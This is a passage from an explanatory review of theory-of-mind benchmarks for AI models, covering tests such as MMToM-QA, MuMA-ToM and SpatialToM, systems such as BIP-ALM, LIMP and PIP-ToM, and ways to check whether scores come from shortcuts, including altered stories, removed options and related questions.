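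To calculate these, BIP-ALM first turns the video and text into a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a list of actions. If the two sources conflict, it keeps the fact from the text. It then works out what the person could see at each step and which locations she could still consider possible. A language model estimates how likely each action is for someone who has that goal and considers those locations possible. This avoids running a planner for every hypothesis, whereas SIMPLE, the system for animated shapes, simulates whole scenes.

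In one example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The question is whether she thinks there is a water glass inside, assuming she wants one. BIP-ALM calculates that her action is 1.82 times as likely if she does. Taken alone, that ratio makes the correct answer 1.82 / 2.82 = 65% probable. In a case like Mary's, where Karen closes an oven without taking the plate inside, the ratio is 1.32, which makes the correct answer 57% probable. BIP-ALM gets both questions right, but with much less confidence than most people would probably have.

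These are the overall scores, where guessing would get 50%:

| Respondent | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |

BIP-ALM received the true outline of every object and the person's true pose, so it did not have to recognise anything in the images. Jin and colleagues also trained its language model on 20,000 examples from 1,000 further videos, made by the same procedure as the test videos. Without that training, the version with LLaMA 2 scored 59.7%. GPT-4V received eight frames from each clip, out of an average of about 1,900. The comparison is good evidence that inverse planning works on this test, but it gives little indication of how well GPT-4V would reason if it could see what happened.

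### How much the text repeats the video

People given only the text scored 82.5%, which kept about three quarters of the 43-point lead over guessing that people had with both text and video. On the two question types about a container that someone is about to open, which make up a third of the test, adding the video did not improve people's scores. A high overall score on MMToM-QA is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a video.

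The video seems to matter more for the other types. The text contains everything needed to answer the question about Mary, namely that the chips are in the first cabinet and that she opened and closed it. Yet on questions of that type, people scored 65.0% with the text alone and 83.3% with the text and video. They may have found it easier to watch someone search a kitchen than to remember a long inventory. A language model might not have that difficulty, so the human gain from video does not show that a model needs it.

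### Two people, with the evidence split between them

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed *MuMA-ToM* to avoid this repetition. It has 225 short episodes with two people in a VirtualHome apartment, and 900 questions with three options each. A third of the questions ask what one person believes about an object's location. Another third ask about her social goal, which can be to help the other person, hinder him or get on with her own business. The rest ask what she believes the other person's goal is.

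The generating program gives each person an object to find or move, a social goal, and beliefs about the apartment that may be right, wrong or undecided. The people talk in 150 of the episodes. If one person is unsure where his object is and the other person is in the same room, he asks her. She tells him where she believes it is if she wants to help, or something that contradicts her belief if she wants to hinder him. GPT-4o makes the sentences sound natural.

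In these episodes, the text contains the conversation, and the video shows what people do, with the conversation as captions. For example, Kevin asks where the magazine is, and Jessica says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows Kevin looking there and not finding it. In the 75 episodes without conversation, the text describes one part of the event and the video shows the other.

Jessica may have lied or made an honest mistake, so each question has to specify some of the facts. In this one, respondents must assume that she knew what was in the cabinet, so the only good explanation is that she was trying to stop Kevin from finding the magazine.

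This works well for social goals, but less well for beliefs. In another episode, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table. These are the possibilities:

| | The beer is there | The beer is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Mary wants to help | She believed what she said and was right | She believed what she said and was wrong |
| Mary wants to hinder | She did not believe what she said, and helped by accident | She did not believe what she said, and misled him |

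In the belief question, the respondent is given the assumption that Mary wants to hinder John, which determines the row that applies. Under that assumption, her belief is the same whether or not he finds the beer. A model could therefore answer from the conversation without watching the video, although Shi and colleagues list John's success among the things a model must understand.

The options can also give too much away. In an episode without conversation, David puts two books on a desk and Sarah moves one of them to a coffee table. The question offers three explanations:

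- Sarah believed David had put the book where he wanted it, and moved it to help him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

Only the third option makes sense, whatever happens in the video, because the others contradict themselves. The options leave out the obvious alternative, that she knew David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to annoy him. The models that Shi and colleagues tested scored below 50% on questions of this kind, so they evidently were not using such contradictions to rule out answers. A stronger model might, and a text-only score would help to show whether it had, but Shi and colleagues did not publish one.

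### How LIMP separates a lie from a mistake

LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) is the system that Shi and colleagues built for MuMA-ToM. It has three stages.

Gemini 1.5 Pro first lists what each person does in the video. Objects are often too small to identify, so its instructions allow it to write that someone grabs "some object". GPT-4o then infers the missing objects from the text. For example, if the conversation is about beer, the object is probably beer. This raised the accuracy of the action lists from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also infers the initial layout from the actions. If someone takes a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been there at the start.

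Next, GPT-4o turns each answer option into a full hypothesis about the person's belief, her social goal and what she thinks the other person wants.

In the last stage, LIMP goes through everything the person did and said. At each step it gives GPT-4o one hypothesis and the events so far, and has it judge whether her next action or remark is likely or unlikely. LIMP takes the probability that GPT-4o assigns to "likely" and multiplies these probabilities over the whole episode. Suppose Jessica's remark about the cabinet gets 0.1 if she knows the magazine isn't there and wants to help, and 0.8 if she wants to hinder. If her other behaviour fits both hypotheses equally well, hindering comes out eight times as probable. (These numbers are invented.)

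LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o by itself, 56.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 93.5% for people. The human score comes from 18 participants, who answered 90 of the questions between them.

GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the true list of actions, so poor vision does not explain most of the gap between it and LIMP. They argue that language models are better at producing a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone than at recognising a lie, and LIMP uses the first ability. Gemini's explanations partly support this. One was that Jessica was helping Michael because she had answered his question, although the beer was not where she said it was.

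LIMP still depends on the video description. In one episode, Gemini reported that Michael took wine from the bathroom cabinet when he had not. LIMP therefore concluded that the wine had been there all along and that Sarah's false directions were meant to help.

### The newest scores on both tests

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for both tests and introduces a system called PIP-ToM. The table gives accuracy in percent and separates models that answer directly from systems that organise the evidence for them. AutoToM is a 2025 system that automatically selects which mental states to include in its calculation.

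| Respondent | MuMA-ToM: belief | Social goal | Belief about a goal | All | MMToM-QA: belief | Goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 |
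| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 |

With GPT-5.4, PIP-ToM scores higher than people on both tests. GPT-5.4 alone does not, and it does no better than guessing on the goal questions in MMToM-QA. The relevant figures for what a model can do without help are 85.4% and 73.8%, though they predate the GPT-6 models.

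PIP-ToM starts from a written list of events and gives each character a separate store of what she saw, did, said or heard. An event that she missed does not enter her store. If she heard a remark, the store records who said it and does not treat it as a fact. PIP-ToM then works out what kind of claim each answer option makes, and adjusts the scores from an underlying model like AutoToM's:

new score = min(1, old score × factor)

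Evidence for an option multiplies its score by a factor above 1, evidence against it multiplies the score by a factor below 1, and missing evidence leaves the score unchanged. For the effects of what people say, the factor is 0.01, 0.08, 1.00 or 1.08, so this kind of evidence can raise a score by at most 8% but can cut it to a hundredth of its value.

Liao and colleagues tested whether the separate stores helped, using 50 stories adapted from Hi-ToM, a text-based test. Each story had four versions, in which an object moved to one of two places and a character either saw the move or missed it. GPT-4o on its own got all four of the character's beliefs right in 6% of the stories, AutoToM in 18% and PIP-ToM in 96%. Without the stores, PIP-ToM's score fell to 12%, even though it always correctly identified the object's real location, so keeping each character's information separate clearly accounted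 for much of its success.

That is a real achievement, but PIP-ToM's scores on the two video tests do not show that it can understand video, because it takes its list of events partly from action records that come with the benchmarks. It also relies on rules written for these kinds of question, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that other mental states may need new rules. Much of the ability evidently comes from the system around the model. On MuMA-ToM, the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B scores 48.3% alone and 85.1% inside PIP-ToM, which is almost the same as GPT-5.4 alone.

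The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on their own may not involve video either. The prompt Liao and colleagues print for these models contains a written story and an instruction to use only that story. This may be why their GPT-4o score on MuMA-ToM is 13 points higher than the score from Shi and colleagues, who gave the model video frames. Scores from the two papers shouldn't be ranked together.

### Seeing the scene as one of the participants

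MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM show the model other people from an outside observer's view. SoMi-ToM, which Fan, Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, places several agents in Minecraft and tests models with both first-person and third-person observations. The first-person view puts the model in a position more like a participant's. A model given only one player's view may lack information that the other players have, so it has to reason about what they know that it hasn't been shown.

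*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes this further in VirtualHome, though with only two agents. The model sees through the camera of one agent, the observer, and must reason about the other, the partner. Its 1,172 questions, of 14 types, cover what the partner can see, what she knows, and how to guide her or coordinate with her.

Yin and colleagues use the camera geometry to work out which objects appear in the partner's view. This is stricter than the rule in MMToM-QA, where a person sees everything in the room that isn't in a closed container, even if she is facing the wall.

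It also allows questions where the correct answer is that the partner can't be sure. In one example, she has seen two bottles on two desks. She doesn't see the observer pick one up, but she sees a bottle arrive somewhere else. She can't tell which bottle moved, so she no longer knows where the one from the left-hand desk is.

These are some of the scores, in percent, for models that answered directly from the images or video:

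| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the partner's beliefs from how she searches | 87.8 | 96.3 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| Work out what she has seen or remembers | 41.6 | 60.9 | 35.5 | 26.4 |
| Work out what she believes after an object moves | 42.9 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 65.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 | 36.6 |

The first task, explaining a search, is the most like MMToM-QA, and GPT-6 Astra gets nearly all of it right. On the third, which tests whether a model can track what someone saw, it does little better than guessing among the five options.

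Some of the difficulty is visual. When Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with written records of the layout, camera positions and actions for a sample of 280 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. The records also contained facts that the video did not show, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to better perception. On questions about moved objects, accuracy reached only 45%. The model often named a definite location when the partner could not have known it.

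The human score of 93.6% is a rough estimate at best. It comes from 70 questions, and all the participants had helped create the test and knew how its rules worked.

### Why researchers use simulators

Researchers can change one fact in a synthetic video and keep the rest of the scene the same, as they can with moving shapes. For example, Yin and colleagues could turn the partner so that she saw a bottle leave, saw it arrive, saw both or saw neither.

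Simulators also make it easy to label what characters believe. Jin and colleagues produced 1,000 training videos with a record of the character's goal and beliefs throughout. Human annotators could label the actions in real footage, but they would have to guess the beliefs, and they would disagree. Privacy is another advantage, since few people would want researchers to film them searching their bedrooms and publish the videos.

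### What the simulated people lack

The characters search sensibly and rarely do anything else, while real people open the fridge out of boredom, forget which cupboard they have checked, and stop to answer the phone. Jin and colleagues partly tested whether this matters by having three people control the character in 40 new videos. BIP-ALM scored 77.0% on these, almost the same as on the main test. This result is reassuring about the planner, but the three people were given goals and had little else to do.

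The social behaviour is even simpler. A character in MuMA-ToM who wants to hinder someone says something that contradicts her own belief, whereas a real person might say she has no idea, or give directions that are true but useless. The goals involve finding or moving 17 kinds of object. Nobody in these episodes is embarrassed, tries to impress a guest or pretends to like a present, and Jin and colleagues list emotions among the things they would like to add.

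Captions also remove tone of voice, and the program doesn't add a nervous look or a pause when it generates a lie. If Jessica lies about the cabinet, she looks the same as she would if she were mistaken.

Jin et al. and Shi et al. both cite earlier work by Puig's group as evidence that VirtualHome activities resemble human ones. That work supports the realism of the movements, but it doesn't show that a model would score similarly on real footage. MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and SpatialToM also all use the same simulator, so good scores on them are not independent evidence of a model's ability.

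Shi and colleagues plan a test set with real videos. Film-based tests such as MoMentS already use human actors, but their stories and questions also differ from those in MuMA-ToM, so a lower score could have several causes. A more direct check would be to have actors perform the MuMA-ToM episodes in a real apartment, ask the same 900 questions, and see how far the scores fall.

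## Checking whether a score comes from a shortcut

Hiring actors to re-create a test is expensive, but a tester can learn a lot by editing the questions and running the model again. The easiest check is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The tester can then change a detail that reverses the correct answer, remove the answer options, and ask several related questions to see whether the answers are consistent.

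### Changing a detail that should not matter

A model that has worked out where Sally will look for her ball should give the same answer if she is renamed Priya and the ball becomes a scarf. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that even adding a single space to a story changed which answer OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favored. In the story, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Asked to continue the sentence "She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. With an extra space before one sentence of the story, "chocolate" became the more likely continuation, at 53%.

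Adding whole sentences of irrelevant facts can have a smaller effect. In *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024) wrote seven basic stories and altered them in ten ways, with 16 questions about each version. Adding irrelevant facts changed the accuracy of four open-weight models by less than 5 percentage points in either direction. With about 110 questions per condition, the standard error is roughly 4 points, so the test detected no effect.

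How a question is asked can also affect the score. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested GPT-4 on 400 questions about everyday social situations. It got 79% right when it chose an option directly and 72% when it had to reason first.

Irrelevant details are hard to write because, as Hu and colleagues point out, readers expect a text to mention only what matters. If a story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a careful reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label, even though the bag is transparent. Changes to names and colours are less likely to mislead readers in this way.

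### Changing a detail that reverses the answer

The story about the bag comes from Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that language models could solve false-belief tasks. In Kosinski's version, Sam cannot see inside the bag. She reads the label and has no reason to doubt it, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next words of "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then changed the story so that the label should no longer settle what Sam believes:

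| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | She cannot tell | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

Take the transparent bag. Sam has found it and is looking at it, so she can see popcorn through the plastic. The label contradicts what she sees, and most people would trust their eyes. GPT-3.5 answered as if she had only the label. A model that followed the rule "people believe the label" would get the original story right and all the others wrong, as GPT-3.5 did. (Playing the triangle films backwards is a visual check of the same kind.)

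Ullman argues that failures like these should carry more weight than an average score gives them. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but gets 213 × 261 wrong. It scores 99%, but it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

Shapira and colleagues turned the idea into a set of 183 questions. They also added stories in which the label is correct, because Kosinski had written only false-belief stories. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models relied on shallow rules. They tested 15 models on six collections. One model scored 96% on the text of Triangle-COPA. On stories about tactless remarks, however, even the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer.

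A model can also fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such facts removes many of the errors. People also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models, according to an experiment that Hu and colleagues cite. A tester should therefore add a control question, such as "What can Sam see?", and try the altered stories on people.

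### Altered stories and reasoning models

By January 2026, most of these alterations no longer defeated the models that researchers tried. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, since newer models might have seen the originals in training. They tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and ran one of them, Claude, with its thinking switched off as well. An answer got full marks only if the explanation was also right. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1:

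| Model | Five alterations (10 questions) | Object moved between see-through containers (2) | Object moved from on top of one thing to another (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, thinking off | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

In the story used for the last column, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room. De Haan and colleagues count "on the suitcase" as the correct answer to where Adu will look, because he can see the flower there. Claude answered "on the chest", and the summary of its reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task".

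That looks like the habit Ullman described, but the answer key is doubtful. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room. The new version leaves this out and still says Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person could reasonably answer that Adu will head for the chest and notice the flower on the way. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. That explanation fits poorly with the results for another of their stories, about a see-through shoe box, which the reasoning models had little trouble with.

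Claude scored 1.00 with its thinking on and 0.70 with it off, which suggests that reasoning helps, though the comparison uses only ten questions. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when the researchers asked "Why?". De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach.

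### False beliefs need true ones beside them

A test that contains only false beliefs cannot catch a model that always expects people to be wrong. ToMi avoids this problem by including true beliefs too. In one of its template-written stories, Jackson and Chloe are in the hall, and the boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The model must say where the boots were, where they are, and what each person believes. Chloe will look in the pantry, but she thinks Jackson will look in the bathtub.

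De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim's group published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. These are some of them, in percent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions, and the average of 68% hides the gap between them. It may have expected a false belief in any story of this type, though some of the true-belief stories may also be unclear. If every false-belief question had a matching true-belief question, o1-preview could have got both right in at most 36% of the pairs.

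This matters for a near-perfect result from March 2026. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tests language models for the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgement of what others believe. Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. The model must say how likely Alice is to look first in each container. In one version, the model is told only that the violin is in a different container, and in two others it is told which one.

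GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version. GPT-4o gave it about 77% when the prompt said where the violin was and 43% when it didn't, and GPT-4o-mini never gave it more than 35%. In a 2007 experiment with the same design, people gave the blue container between 59% and 71%. People rated the container holding the violin 11 points higher when they knew the violin was there, and another 15 points higher if that container also stood where the blue one had been.

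Across 1,350 answers, changing the names, objects and colours made no significant difference, so GPT-5 passes the first check. But the task has no version that reverses the answer. Alice's belief is false every time, so a program that always named the container where she left the violin would also score 100%. The test needs a version in which Alice watches her sister through the window, so that her belief is true.

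### Taking away the answer options

Options can give a model something to work backwards from. Hi-ToM, a 2023 collection of stories with up to fourth-order questions, shows how. In one story, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper:

| What happens | Where the pepper is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone enters | Blue suitcase |
| Sophia moves it and leaves | Blue bottle |
| Jacob leaves | Blue bottle |
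| Lily moves it and leaves | Green pantry |
| Lucas leaves | Green pantry |
| Alexander moves it and leaves | Blue suitcase |

An example of a fourth-order question is "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" The answer is the blue bottle, because they all saw Jacob leave while the pepper was there. A simple rule gives the same answer: find who in the chain left first, and name where the pepper was at that moment. The rule works for any chain of people in this story, but it is less reliable for the Hi-ToM stories that include lies.

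The question offers 15 containers as options, but only three of them appear in the story. A model that picks at random among those three would score 33%, which is a better baseline for a story like this than the 6.7% from guessing among all 15.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from Hi-ToM, so the models had to name the container themselves. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off. Gong and colleagues found that, when given options, the reasoning models often went through them one by one, looking for reasons to accept them, instead of following the story through.

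This check works only if the story contains the exact answer. Questions in ToMATO, which includes characters' private thoughts, and ToMBench, a broad collection of short social stories, can have many sensible answers. Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options until the model had finished thinking. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a model could reach a reasonable conclusion that resembled none of the options.

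### When longer reasoning does not help

Gong and colleagues compared nine models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
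| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

Reasoning raised scores on ToMBench, lowered them on ToMATO and had mixed effects on Hi-ToM. Scores fell most on complicated questions. On Hi-ToM, R1 scored 76% on first-order questions and V3 scored 65%, but on fourth-order questions R1 scored 20% and V3 scored 61%. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting cut its Hi-ToM score from 83.8% to 69.3%. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO and ToMBench.

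Some of R1's wrong replies on Hi-ToM may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token. R1's wrong answers cluster at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and Gong and colleagues cite this as evidence that long deliberation causes models to make mistakes in theory-of-mind tasks.

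A cut-off would explain other results too. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Further thinking might have misled it, or it might otherwise never have finished. The cut-off explains the ToMATO results less convincingly, because R1's wrong answers were not concentrated at such lengths and reasoning still lowered the score in every comparison. Anyone who repeats the experiment should raise the limit and count unfinished replies separately.

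More reasoning effort can raise or lower a model's score. On the reworded ToMi, o3-mini's accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort, while o1's rose from 37% to 49%. Reported scores for reasoning models should therefore include the effort setting and the token limit.

### Asking related questions

Nickel and colleagues applied the idea behind FANToM's all-correct score to their altered stories. Llama-2-70B answered 73.7% of individual questions correctly, but it answered all 16 correctly for only 3 of the 68 versions (4.4%).

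A model can answer a test's question correctly and still misunderstand other beliefs in the story. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bawatneh and colleagues therefore had models list every relevant belief in 895 stories. The best F1 score, which combines the share of listed beliefs that were right with the share of expected beliefs that the model found, was 61.6%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the answer key, so part of the shortfall may be disagreement between models about which beliefs are relevant.

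*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's predictions and explanations come from a single causal account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In the test scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about what is inside, and he may dislike one of the fruits. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he believes the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes.

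The researchers tested all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires and recorded how likely GPT-4o rated each choice. Its predictions fit a model that combined beliefs, desires and effort better than they fit simpler versions, including one that always chose the box, which is the right answer 85% of the time. So far, GPT-4o seemed to reason sensibly.

Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every fruit problem has an exact counterpart here, with waiting in place of walking. If GPT-4o applied the same principles to both, its answers should be closely correlated:

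| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

The last check compares a model's predictions with its explanations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Jason believes there are only oranges in the box, and a model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he dislikes oranges and 0.1 if he likes them. If both were equally likely beforehand and he does walk to the basket, the model should assign a 90% probability to his disliking oranges. An answer of 50% would be inconsistent with its own predictions. GPT-4o failed this check in both settings. It also failed a more lenient check, which required only that it predict the action it was explaining when given the beliefs and desires it had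 inferred.

The second and third checks test whether GPT-4o's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they match a person's. Even a sensible person might treat the two settings differently, because walking 50 steps is a small nuisance and waiting for an hour and a half is a large one. The same correlation measured in people would show how far 0.48 falls short. The contradictions within one setting are harder to excuse, and they are the best evidence here that a model can predict well without a coherent theory. They come from only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about the GPT-6 models.

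### Matching people's answers or matching how they reach them

Researchers often disagree about these results because they use different standards. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching human behaviour, where a model has to give the answers people give, and matching human computation, where it also has to reach those answers the way people do.

One argument for judging a model by its behaviour is that someone who uses it to predict how a colleague will take an email needs good predictions, whatever produces them. Another is that psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states, so a tester who requires the human method has to pick a theory first. And if a model relies on a crude rule, its answers should eventually reveal it. De Haan and colleagues favour judging behaviour, and treat acting as if one had the skill as equivalent to having it.

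Hu and colleagues prefer to judge a model by its computation, because no test can cover more than a tiny part of social life. They imagine an engineer who hears that an animal is said to recognise itself in a mirror if it touches a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but it can't do anything else that self-recognition makes possible. Developers can also train a closed model on every published failure until it passes, much as someone could add products to a multiplication table without learning to multiply.

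The two standards lead to different judgments of GPT-5's result on the violin task. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, but people gave the blue container a probability of only 59% to 71%. If the goal is to predict real people, this difference is an error, and GPT-5 still overestimated the figure, at 80% to 85%, when asked to predict how people would answer. Under the computation standard, the score is weak evidence, because GPT-5 could have produced it either by reasoning carefully about Alice or by applying a fixed rule.

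The standards also treat a single failure differently. One wrong answer in 100 lowers the score by one point if the standard is behaviour, but if the standard is computation, it may show that the other 99 came from a rule. That inference holds only if the hard question didn't also require something else, such as knowing how transparent plastic works. For most practical purposes, a tester can start with behaviour and use altered and related questions to find out how far the good behaviour extends.

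### Searching for stories that models get wrong

Writing altered stories by hand is slow. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and searches for ones that are difficult for a model. It uses A\*, a search method best known from route planning, where it repeatedly extends the unfinished route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. ExploreToM instead extends the unfinished stories that are most likely to lead to wrong answers.

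Generating questions and keeping those a model fails is an efficient way to find weaknesses, and it can supply new questions after old ones have leaked into training data. For example, it revealed that models are poor at keeping track of how a situation changes. But selecting questions this way changes what the score means. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 900 of 1,000 generated questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the test keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%.

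The search can also collect faulty questions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a model gives the truly correct answer to all of those and to 95% of the rest. It makes 49 real mistakes, but 69 of its answers are marked wrong. The faulty questions, which were 2% of the original set, make up 29% of the apparent failures. ExploreToM reduces this risk because a program guides the stories, but the program's rules still need checking.

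A low score on such a test shows where a model is weak, but not how often it would fail on ordinary stories. To estimate that, a tester needs a random sample from the same generator. To compare models fairly, the tester should select the questions using a model that is not in the comparison.

*Explore Theory of Mind* reports that training on the same stories raised scores on well-known tests by up to 29 points. Those tests use similar stories about who saw what, so the gain could come from better tracking of beliefs or from practice with the format. Testing on stories from a different source, with a few details changed to reverse the answers, would help to tell which.

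## Checking whether a model uses what it infers

Suppose a model is given FANToM's main example and correctly answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed of Linda's dog. The model then joins the conversation and asks Kailey whether she has ever owned a golden retriever like Linda's, failing to use what it inferred about her. A question-answering test would miss this failure because it scores only the answer, and its question already prompts the model to consider what someone knows.

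### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models as "broken" because they measure only what it calls literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap". Testers have to check for this gap in language models. Psychologists can usually ignore it, because a child who knows where her friend will look for a toy will normally use that knowledge when she hides one.

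Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward that a player misses by not choosing the best reply to this particular partner:

regret = Σ (reward from the best reply − reward received)

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move, such as Rock. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against Rock, a player who always chooses Paper earns 100 points. One who picks the three moves equally often earns about 0, a regret of about 1 point per round.

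| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted nearly every move but earned only about 3 points out of 100, because it picked its own moves evenly. That is a sound strategy against an unknown opponent, since nobody can exploit it, but it ignores what the model has learned about this one. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly despite predicting its partner's moves quite badly. In the same game, it did much worse against a partner that reacted to the model's moves, with a regret of 0.91.

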